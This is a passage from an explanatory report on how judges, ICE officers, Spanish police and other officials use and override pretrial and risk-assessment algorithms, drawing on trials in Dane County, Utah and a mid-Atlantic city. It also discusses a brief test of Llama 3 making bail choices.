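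Before the results were known, Greiner asked Hanson how he would react if the tool had no effect on misconduct or jail time. "I'd be astonished," Hanson said. He believed the report improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have". He based this view on years of use, but he had no way to see how his cases would have turned out without the report.

The Utah results for new arrests are similar. Weighting Imai and colleagues' rearrest rates by the number of people in each row of the table gives a two-year rate of about 16 percent without the tool and 17 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges with the tool released noticeably more people without payment, so this is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants less cash bail, though it doesn't rule out a small increase in crime.

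Griffin and colleagues offer two best guesses to explain Dane County's results. One is that the PSA predicted poorly there. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest.

The selective labels problem weakens that evidence. If the commissioner released high-scoring people mostly when there was good reason to trust them, those released would miss court less often than other people with the same scores, and the scores would seem less informative than they are. Closer supervision of people with high scores could have the same effect. In Utah, the recommendations did separate people by risk of rearrest to some extent. In cases decided without the tool, about 13 percent of the people it would have recommended releasing had a new arrest, compared with 22 percent of the rest.

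The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect on misconduct. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of people in Dane County would commit misconduct under one bail decision, such as a signature bond, but not under a stricter one, such as low cash bail, while the rest would behave the same way under either. No one can observe a person under both decisions, so this estimate depends on statistical assumptions. If it is roughly right, even a perfect prediction would seldom have helped, because the choice of bail rarely changed what people did.

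The lack of a visible effect on misconduct in Dane County is what one would expect whether the commissioner used the tool well or badly, because the trial was too small to detect a plausible effect. Suppose the tool changes six of every 100 bail decisions, and 5 percent of the people affected respond to bail. Then it changes the behavior of 0.3 people per 100. The net effect in Dane County would be even smaller, because some decisions became harsher and others more lenient. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points would require several hundred thousand cases in each group, and the trial had 2,262 cases in its first year.

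Neither explanation accounts for the lack of change in jail time, which depends on who stays locked up rather than on how people behave after release. The most likely reason is that the harsher and more lenient changes offset each other. Many of the harsher changes also involved bail of $500 or less, which some people could pay quickly. Circuit judges could revise bail later, and few of them consulted the PSA report when doing so. A modest effect might also have gone undetected because jail stays vary so much. In the interim data, the confidence interval for the difference in average jail time was 13 days wide.

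### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Outcomes could stay the same even if the tool made individual decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore looked for changes in two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Unnecessary bail can't be observed directly because of the selective labels problem, but random assignment lets researchers measure how much the tool changed how often it occurs.

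In Imai and colleagues' first-year counts, 52.4 percent of all defendants in the group without the tool received a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1 percent in the group with it. Because assignment was random, about the same share of each group would have had no new arrest if released on a signature bond. If that share was 70 percent, then 17.6 percent of the group without the tool and 16.9 percent of the group with it received cash bail they didn't need. A different share, such as 65 or 75 percent, would change both figures but not the 0.7-point difference between them.

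Visible mistakes, meaning signature bonds followed by a new arrest, also fell slightly, from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. Together, the two changes add up to an improvement of just under 2 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake for any type of misconduct. They also found no sign that the tool made the commissioner better at choosing which recommendations to override.

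The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but the estimates are not precise enough to show that the tool was useless. A simple comparison of the counts has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, though the researchers' adjustments for defendants' characteristics should narrow it somewhat. The tool changed only about 6 percent of decisions, so it could have reduced errors by at most about 6 points, even if every change had been an improvement.

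#### Letting the tool decide

The tool never decided alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate a range for how well it would have done. When the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, the researchers could see how the person behaved. If the person behaved well, following the tool would have meant unnecessary bail. When the tool recommended a signature bond and the commissioner set cash bail, the researchers could not see what the person would have done on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst possibilities.

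Following the tool alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner's decisions did, with or without the tool's help, especially for nonwhite defendants. The tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher for new violent arrests. The rate of signature bonds followed by misconduct generally did not differ significantly.

Whether the commissioner's decisions were better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the commissioner did clearly better than the tool alone if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date. For violent arrests, the commissioner did better even if one unnecessary cash bail is only about a third as bad as one arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool alone was clearly better.

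The result of this comparison depends partly on Dane County's grid. A more lenient grid would have turned the same scores into fewer recommendations for cash bail, and so fewer unnecessary ones. The researchers also looked for the best rule for when to show the report. For new arrests, the best rule was to provide it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. This would lower the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never providing it.

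They then tested Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, as a replacement for the commissioner. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the information the PSA uses about each person, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It chose unnecessary bail significantly more often than the commissioner did, again with generally no significant difference in the other kind of mistake. They did not give the model the police officer's account of the arrest or the lawyers' arguments, and it is far weaker than current models. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a current model with that information would perform.

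### Predicting what bail would change

Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit misconduct on a signature bond. But if that person would do the same after paying bail, the bail has achieved nothing. In their Utah paper, Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" to deal with this. A risk score estimates what a person will do if released without payment, while a triage score also considers what the person would do under the alternatives. It sorts people into four groups:

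| Group | New arrest if released without payment? | New arrest if the judge sets cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Suppose two defendants each have a 30 percent chance of a new arrest if released without payment. Cash bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10 percent but would not change the second's. Both would get the same risk score and the same recommendation from a grid, although bail would help only in the first case. If Griffin and colleagues are right that bail affects about 5 percent of people, the second kind of defendant is much more common.

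Imai and colleagues developed a way to judge decisions by this standard and tried it on the Utah data, but they have not built a triage score that a court could use. Their method requires that, among people whose files look the same, those who got cash bail be no more or less likely to offend than those who did not. Random assignment does not guarantee this. The assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts because the researchers had everything the judges saw, including the arresting officers' statements.

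When the researchers assumed that cash bail does more harm, decisions made with the PSA rated better than decisions made without it under a wider range of other assumptions, mainly because judges who saw the PSA set cash bail less often. The Utah trial can therefore show that the tool made judges more lenient, but whether that was an improvement depends partly on how harmful one thinks cash bail is.

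### How far the results extend

Hanson heard most of the Dane County cases, so thousands more cases would have given a more precise estimate of the tool's influence on him but very little information about other judges. This is a serious limitation because judges varied widely in Virginia and Kentucky.

Hanson also thought that as he grew familiar with the PSA, he became better at guessing its scores in cases without a report. If those guesses affected his decisions, the tool influenced both groups, and the difference between them understates its effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest, as did the Utah researchers, so judges could not be remembering an earlier report on the same person, but they could still learn how the scores work.

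*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* argues that seeing the tool in only half of cases could also change how a judge uses it. The judge might ignore it to treat everyone consistently, and rely on it more if it were always there. But a judge who sees it in every case might tire of frequent high-risk warnings, or lose trust after watching more of its predictions fail. One remedy is to give different judges the tool in different shares of their cases, which would require many more judges than Dane County had.

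To count mistakes, Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that the report affects defendants' behavior only through the bail decision. This is doubtful in Dane County, where Hanson usually mentioned the report in front of the defendant, and where the report also set the level of supervision for many of the people it covered. If closer supervision improved some defendants' behavior, the method would wrongly credit the bail decision. The assumption is safer in Utah, where defendants had no hearing at which they could learn about the report.

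The Dane County and Utah trials are part of a series of trials with similar designs. Griffin and colleagues planned to use the other sites to check whether the PSA's weak predictions and bail's small effect on behavior were specific to Dane County.

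## Whether judges or the tool are right when they disagree

A judge who overrides a tool keeps control of the decision but may make it worse. In Dane County, human decisions, nearly all made by one commissioner, were better than the tool's alone on some measures. Studies covering dozens of judges have mostly found that the algorithm did better.

To tell whether an override was right, researchers need to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They can do this where shift schedules assign cases to judges almost at random (quasi-random assignment), as in the test of New York judges' predictions described earlier. Researchers can then use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by strict judges might have behaved.

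### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

A strict judge who releases only the safest-looking defendants should see little misconduct among them, even if the judge is a mediocre predictor. To avoid mistaking strictness for skill, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, it estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

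Suppose the judge's 100 cases turn out like this:

| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| 80 lowest scores | 72 people, 8 commit misconduct | 8 people, outcome unknown |
| 20 highest scores | 8 people, 4 commit misconduct | 12 people, outcome unknown |

The judge released 80 people, and 12 of them committed misconduct, a rate of 15 percent. The tool would have released everyone in the top row. Eight of those people are known to have committed misconduct, and up to eight more might have if the judge had released them. The tool's rate is therefore between 10 and 20 percent, so the judge's records can't show whether the judge or the tool did better.

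The other judges' records narrow the range. Suppose that judges who release 80 percent of low-scoring defendants have a misconduct rate of 10.5 percent among those they release, and judges who release 90 percent have a rate of 11.5 percent. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases all low-scoring defendants gives 12.5 percent, or 10 people out of 80. On this estimate, the judge's overrides led to two extra cases of misconduct and raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

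A different judge might release only 70 people but choose them strictly in order of score. That judge would override ten recommendations to release, yet the people released would have the same misconduct rate as under the tool at a release rate of 70 percent. Under this method, those overrides count as a difference in caution, not as mistakes.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city had built its own tool and updated it several times using data on local defendants. The tool recommended detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16 percent of cases. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was by video and lasted less than five minutes.

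The advice seems to have influenced the judges. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although the score on the report also rose from 5 to 6 there. Judges still overrode 18 percent of all recommendations, including 54 percent of those to detain and 12 percent of those to release. Because the tool seldom recommended detention, judges released about eight people against its advice in every 100 cases and detained about ten. They therefore released nearly as many people as the tool recommended releasing, but some of them were different people.

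The overrides made decisions less accurate on average. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher, or about 15 percent, than it would have been under the tool's recommendations at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better, and that 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

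That last figure is the most startling and the least certain. Its margin of error is about 28 points either way, compared with about 12 for the estimate that 90 percent did worse than the tool. The figure depends on how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released everyone, which Angelova and colleagues put at 14.7 percent. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. Together, these numbers imply that only about 9 percent of the detained would have committed misconduct, so judges were detaining people who were safer on average than those they released. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about two points. At the top of that range, about 20 percent of the detained would have committed misconduct, and the judges would have done better than chance.

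The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more robust. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis using the extended line only as far as the most lenient judge, and tried both best-case and worst-case assumptions for everyone beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. Without quasi-random assignment, that share could have been anywhere from zero to 98 percent.

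Some of the difference may come from money bail rather than from judges' predictions. The study counts a defendant as released if the person got out before trial, including by paying. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 may be willing to release the defendant, but if the defendant can't pay, the study counts the person as detained. As a result, a safe defendant without money can stay in jail while a riskier one with money leaves. That is a failure of the bail decision, but it can happen even when the judge has ranked both defendants' risk correctly.

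*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) uses a different method and also finds that judges made mistakes by overriding a tool, in this case Virginia's pretrial tool. It estimates that judges released only 55 percent of the people whom the tool had correctly recommended for release, but detained 85 percent of those whom it had correctly recommended for detention. The method uses a statistical model to infer how each defendant would have behaved, so these figures depend heavily on the model being right.

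### What the better judges did differently

The differences among the city's judges were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the first predicted performance in the second. On average, a judge whose misconduct rate was predicted to be one point worse than the tool's was about 0.7 points worse in the later cases.

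They then divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger group was loosely defined to include any judge with less than a 90 percent estimated probability of doing worse than the tool. Even so, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often. Experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree did not distinguish the two groups, but former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger one.

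The stronger and weaker judges made similar use of the facts that the tool also used, such as age and criminal history. To see what other information added, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so the other information they considered was helping. The weaker judges would have made better decisions by following the model of theirs.

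The written reports suggest where the weaker judges went wrong. They were less willing than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, although both did predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the stronger judges did for people with the same scores. The stronger judges used supervision, orders to stay away from a victim, and drug or alcohol conditions more often.

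Weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing a case about someone else's violent crime. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Yet release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts before returning to normal. The fall came from the weaker judges and mainly affected people whom the tool recommended releasing. Nonwhite defendants' chance of release fell by 10 percentage points, while white defendants' barely changed. Misconduct among those released did not detectably decrease.

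Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and the defendant's finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, particularly race. With so few judges, this is only a hint about which information is useful, but it suggests that a judge can know something worth adding to a score.

A judge can also have a reason for an odd-looking decision and still decide badly. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County after its 2019 settlement. Small formulas could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions. The researchers read the files for a sample of the decisions that no good formula could reproduce, and they traced every one to a data error, charges in another county, or case details missing from the database.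 Yet when they matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, and two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. A defendant's chance of release therefore still depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty.

### Judges facing reelection

If judges override the tool poorly because they are careless, closer public attention might improve their overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this by following 55 bail judges through a partisan election in 2017. Seventeen were up for reelection, and the other 38 served as a comparison. Over the whole period, judges released 67 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining, according to the paper's appendix.

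Just before the vote, the judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal soon afterward, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not lead judges to use the tool more effectively.

The timing fits McLaughlin and Spiess's prediction that judges who fear blame will follow advice mainly when it recommends detention. Respect for the tool's accuracy can't explain the change, because the tool was no more accurate in October than in January. But every judge had the tool, so the study can't show how much the recommendation affected their decisions. Campaigning judges might have become stricter with high-risk defendants even if they had never seen a score.

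The steady misconduct rate doesn't show that the extra detentions failed to prevent misconduct, either. The tool recommended detention in only one case in five. If judges released ten fewer of every 100 people in that group, they would release two fewer of every 100 defendants overall. If 30 percent of those additional detainees would have committed misconduct, the total rate would fall by 0.6 points, a change that could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

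### Judges and new algorithms in New York

The best-known argument for using algorithms in bail decisions is based on data from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a machine-learning model on records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. It predicted missed court dates, the only risk that New York's judges could legally consider. The judges never saw the model's predictions, so the study tests their accuracy rather than how they respond to advice.

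Judges released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released then missed court. The judges may have recognized the risk but been very reluctant to detain people. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared whom stricter and more lenient judges detained. A stricter judge who agreed with the model's ranking would start by detaining the riskiest people whom lenient judges released. The judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

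Stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced missed court dates by about 19 percent. If they had detained people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with a jailing rate only 6.3 points higher than the lenient judges'. This comparison is persuasive because it involves only extra detentions, and the lenient judges had released similar people, so there are records of how those people behaved after release.

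The study's most quoted figures depend on a stronger assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that following the model could cut missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42 percent without more missed court dates. Following the model would mean releasing some people whom judges had detained. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved, so the estimates assume they would have acted like released people with similar records. The gains would be smaller if judges detained them because of something alarming that the records left out, though Kleinberg and colleagues still found gains under fairly extreme versions of that possibility. They also note that the figures show what better predictions could achieve and are not a proposal to let an algorithm decide.

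*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022; journal version 2024) analyzes the same data more cautiously. Kleinberg and colleagues pool all the judges, which Rambachan points out assumes that the judges share the same priorities and the same unrecorded information. Rambachan tests each judge separately and lets priorities vary with facts such as the defendant's race and age. This test produced the estimate, described earlier, that at least 20 percent of the city's busiest judges make systematic mistakes in predicting missed court dates. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well, the figure rose to at least 64 percent.

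The worst mistakes all involved people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. Judges treated these two groups too much alike, as if the safest defendants were riskier than they were and the riskiest were safer. In the middle of the range, sensible priorities and unrecorded information could explain every judge's decisions.

An algorithm is most useful in the cases that look easiest. Rambachan estimates that for judges who make systematic mistakes, letting an algorithm decide only the cases with the highest and lowest predicted risk would do at least as well as the judge, and up to 20 percent better, however one weighs wrongful releases against wrongful detentions. Letting it decide every case could do up to 25 percent worse than the judge for some weightings. These percentages compare the worst results consistent with the data, because we can't observe what detained people would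 have done if released.

### Why the Dane County trial came out differently

In Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner imposed. This does not necessarily contradict the studies above, which examined a different question.

| Study | Algorithm | Misconduct counted | Outcomes of detained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | The city's tool, at each judge's own release rate | Missed court or new arrest | Projected from lenient judges' cases |
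| Kleinberg and colleagues | A new model | Mainly missed court | Assumed to match similar people who were released |
| Rambachan | A new model | Mainly missed court | Limited by lenient judges' cases |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues (Dane County) | The PSA with the county's grid | Missed court, new arrest and new violent arrest, separately | Best and worst possibilities |

The most important difference between the studies is how strict the tool was compared with the human decision-maker. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as Dane County's grid produced them, and the grid was stricter than the commissioner. Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in strictness by moving the tool's cutoff until it released as many people as the judge. The PSA's scores could therefore have ranked Dane County's defendants at least as well as the commissioner did, and its recommendations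 would still have done worse because the people who filled in the grid made it too strict.

The verdict also depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Angelova and colleagues compare judges and the tool at a fixed release rate, where both would detain the same number of people, so they don't have to decide how many missed court dates justify one unnecessary detention. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail at a different rate than judges imposed it, so the verdict depended on how the errors were weighted.

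The tools may also have differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city's tool was built for its own defendants, and the New York models used far more detail than the PSA's nine factors. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* reports that in data from one experiment, the PSA's recommendations matched what defendants later did only about 54 percent of the time. But this standard is harsh. If a group has a 30 percent risk of misconduct and the grid recommends bail for all of them, the recommendation counts as wrong for the 70 percent who behave well, even if the county considers a 30 percent risk too high.

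The studies also defined "release" differently. In the Wisconsin and Utah trials, it referred to the judge's order. As Imai and colleagues point out, someone counted as released could still be in jail because of another case or an immigration hold. In the mid-Atlantic study, it meant that the person actually got out, so a judge's results depended partly on who could pay bail.

Finally, the people being evaluated were different. The Dane County commissioner heard lawyers for both sides, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges had usually decided before anyone spoke. The commissioner may have been as capable as the best 10 percent of those judges, or the hearings may have supplied useful information that the mid-Atlantic judges' reports did not. A single trial can't separate these explanations.

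### Whether prediction is the right test

All of these comparisons measure how well judges predict misconduct, so a decision made for another reason, such as keeping a parent with their children, can look like a mistake. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing what to predict and how to measure accuracy is itself a value judgment.

Angelova and colleagues reply that in the city they studied, the law lets bail judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and the court tells judges this explicitly. A judge who pursues other aims may predict misconduct well but still does worse at the job the law assigns. They accept that their method would not suit sentencing, where judges may legitimately consider several aims, as Virginia's judges seem to have done when they treated young defendants leniently.

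The researchers also tested whether the weaker judges had other aims. If these judges were concentrating on serious crimes and tolerating missed court dates, they should have done better when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, but 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool by that measure. The weaker judges weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of the judges treated equally risky defendants of different races more alike than the tool did, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. At least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool in every group the researchers examined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge.

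The reply is convincing about what the law requires of these judges but less convincing about what makes a good bail decision. Comparing judge and tool at the same release rate treats every detention as equally harmful. Suppose a judge can detain only one of two people, a single mother with a 25 percent risk of missing court or a man with no dependents and a 20 percent risk. Many people would detain the man, but the comparison counts that as a ranking error, and the researchers had no data on family ties to check for such choices. Still, these choices would have to be very common to account for a 15 percent increase in misconduct, and they don't explain why judges became stricter after hearing about a stranger's crime.

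### Who should be able to override

Frequent overrides are good evidence that judges still hold the power to decide. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool in nearly one case in five, and most of them used that power badly by the standard their own law sets. To reduce misconduct without increasing detention, a court there would have to take away some of that power or get judges to use it differently.

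A blanket ban on overrides would also stop the judges whose overrides help. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule about human oversight will suit every court, because a rule's effect depends on the skill of the people it covers. Courts could not reliably restrict overrides to the stronger judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Some judges would lose the power to override on the basis of a few hundred cases and a good deal of chance.

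The alternatives leave the judge's authority in place. A court could build the facts that stronger judges use into the tool, or teach other judges which facts to ignore. Angelova and colleagues also suggest giving judges regular feedback about the people they released who went on to commit misconduct. This feedback would teach judges about only one kind of mistake, because no one can observe which of the people in jail would have come back to court.

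## Advisory tools used by police, immigration and child-welfare officers

Judges are unusual among the officials who use risk tools because no manager has to approve a bail decision. Police officers, immigration officers and social workers have supervisors who can question or reverse what they do. If judges override tools mainly because they are independent, these other officials should follow advice much more closely.

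### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether to detain people while it tries to deport them. Its officers consider flight risk and danger, much as bail judges do, and get advice from software called the Risk Classification Assessment. The software used to recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the release option and made referrals two-thirds less common. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

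*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made just before and just after the software change. The share of people released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. The software change is the most likely cause, because the people ICE arrested are unlikely to have changed much overnight. However, a new order from managers in the same week would have looked the same in the data.

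Once the tool advised detention for nearly everyone, officers rejected that advice only slightly more often, though they should have rejected it much more often if they had been weighing each case for themselves. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

Before June 2017, the officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no setting in which judges almost never overrode advice to detain. Harris County's hearing officers came close, but they were mostly following a bail schedule.

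NYCLU (2020), a court declaration based on ICE records that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained, shows that a low risk score came to have little effect on whether ICE detained people in New York. The share of people rated low risk whom ICE held without bond rose from about 53 percent to more than 96 percent after the change.

### Several changes on one day

Hausman's study shows that changing ICE's software changed officers' decisions, but not whether the new predictions or the new recommendations caused this, because, as Albright points out, ICE changed both at the same time. Suppose the old version would have given someone a low flight-risk score and recommended release, while the new version gives a higher score and recommends detention. An officer who detains that person may believe the new score, or may doubt it and follow the recommendation anyway. Kentucky's scoring formula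 did not change, so Albright could separate the two effects there.

The drop in referrals could also explain most of the lost releases. Suppose the old tool referred 27 of every 100 people to a supervisor, and supervisors released six of them. If referrals fell to nine and supervisors released the same proportion, they would release only two. If officers detained everyone who was no longer referred, the drop in referrals would account for four of the five lost releases, even if recommendations to release had never swayed any officer.

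These uncertainties matter less for the question of who was in control. Whichever change had the most effect, ICE's managers roughly halved releases by editing software, while officers still formally made the decisions. Kentucky's legislature had also used a tool to change policy, but through a published law that defense lawyers could cite in court. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes openly, as they should any other policy change.

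*The Human Factor* examines 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the algorithm, and finds that officers' rate of disagreement with the tool also followed the national electoral cycle. Electoral pressure can evidently affect officials who, like ICE officers, don't run for office.

ICE has since gone further than changing its tool's advice, and now claims that detention is mandatory for many immigrants. Villagran (2026) reports in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against this policy and that the Supreme Court may soon decide the matter. Where detention is mandatory, officers have no choice about release, so a risk score cannot inform that decision.

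### Spanish police and the danger to victims

Spain's VioGén system estimates the danger to women who have suffered violence from a current or former male partner. When police learn of a case, an officer fills in a form and the software calculates a risk level. Between July 2007 and January 2025, police used the system to make more than 7.1 million assessments covering over 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026) reports that VioGén had 106,972 active cases on September 30, 2026.

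Under the new protocol, which took effect on June 30, 2025, the risk level can be low, medium, high or extreme. Each level comes with protective measures that police must apply, from occasional contact to permanent surveillance. The system resembles Dane County's supervision levels, which applied unless someone chose otherwise. Officers can raise the computed level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture, but they can't lower it.

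The software can also raise its own rating. In 2019, after public alarm over killings of women whom the system had rated at little or no risk, the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of very serious or lethal violence. A high result on this scale automatically raised a low rating to medium or high, according to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an evaluation by a team of Valencian academics.

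#### How often police keep the computed level

The most quoted figure about VioGén is that police keep the risk level it computes in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* uses this figure to argue that the decision is being left to an algorithm. Eticas audited the system from outside, by reverse engineering, after the ministry did not take up its offer of a free internal audit. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the figure to a 2014 study, which would make it older than both the homicide scale and the current protocol.

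Even in 2014, the figure probably overstated how often officers agreed with the system. Suppose an officer handles 100 cases and thinks the level is right in 80, too high in 15 and too low in five. The officer can raise the level in the five cases but can't lower it in the 15, so the records show that the officer kept the level in 95 percent of cases, despite agreeing with it in only 80 percent.

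Officers also influence the risk level before the software calculates it. The version of the form that Martínez Garay's team studied had 35 indicators, including whether the man showed exaggerated jealousy. Two policewomen told the team that nearly every item required the officer to make a judgment. An officer who fears for a woman's safety may read an ambiguous answer as a warning sign, get a higher level, and have no reason to override it. Officers may therefore agree with the software partly because it reflects their own view, as could happen with Virginia's pretrial officers.

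#### Whether the police are right to rely on it

Martínez Garay summarizes a 2016 study that followed 407 cases for three months:

| Initial rating | Cases | New report of violence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apparent risk | 211 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Low, medium or high risk | 196 | 17 | 8.7% |

The system had flagged 17 of the 20 women who reported new violence, but it had also flagged 179 women who reported none. Police protection may have prevented some attacks on the women it flagged, and other attacks may have gone unreported. Martínez Garay's team considers the many false alarms acceptable when police use the risk level to protect women, because this barely restricts the men's rights. The team would object if judges used the same level automatically to justify jailing a suspect before trial.

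The killings of women with low ratings have drawn far more attention. In a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the victims had been rated at negligible or low risk, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). In 2024, 83 percent of active cases were classified as facing little risk. If that share was similar when the killings took place, a woman with a higher rating was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one with a lower rating, so the ratings did distinguish between more and less dangerous cases. Women with lower ratings still made up most of the victims because there were so many more of them.

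An officer who checked low ratings carefully might have saved some of these women, but homicides are so rare that the officer would have struggled to know which ratings to raise. Many victims are also never known to the police. AIthropology Lab reports that partners or former partners had killed 47 women in 2026 by November 23, and that 34 of the women had no earlier complaint on record.

In October 2026, Madrid's regional government called for an urgent review of VioGén's algorithms because only 1 percent of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). That share alone doesn't show that the ratings are too low, because that depends on what happens to the women in the other 99 percent of cases. In November, Spain's transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to hand over records of the system's technical faults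 (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). The ministry is also preparing another risk protocol after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings. The next government will have to introduce it, according to Borraz (2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*).

### Prison risk ratings in Catalonia

Catalonia's prison service uses RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend violently, along with four other risks. Prison boards decide how strict a prisoner's regime should be, and courts can review their decisions.

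Martínez Garay's team found that RisCanvi is fairly good at identifying prisoners with a low risk of violent reoffending but much worse at identifying those with a high risk. Many people with high ratings do not commit another violent crime. The team believes the officials who run RisCanvi understand this and reasonably treat a low rating as grounds for more freedom without treating a high one as automatic grounds for a stricter regime.

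Prosecutors tend to rely heavily on medium and high ratings in court, without allowing for errors in them. A rating can therefore have more influence on people who know less about it. Even if prison staff treated a high rating with caution, the prisoner could still lose in court because of it.

Catalonia makes this easier to study than the Spanish ministry does, because it publishes anonymized data on RisCanvi and commissioned an outside audit that appeared in 2024. Martínez Garay's analysis of the data suggests that prisoners with mental health problems, addictions or very poor backgrounds receive unusually severe treatment, which does not seem justified.

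### Child-welfare workers who corrected the tool

Child-welfare agencies use risk scores to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Research on the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favorable to overrides than most research on judges. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who overrode erroneous scores. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied overrides that narrowed a racial gap. Riley cites both papers as evidence that caseworkers' overrides may improve accuracy and reduce disparities.

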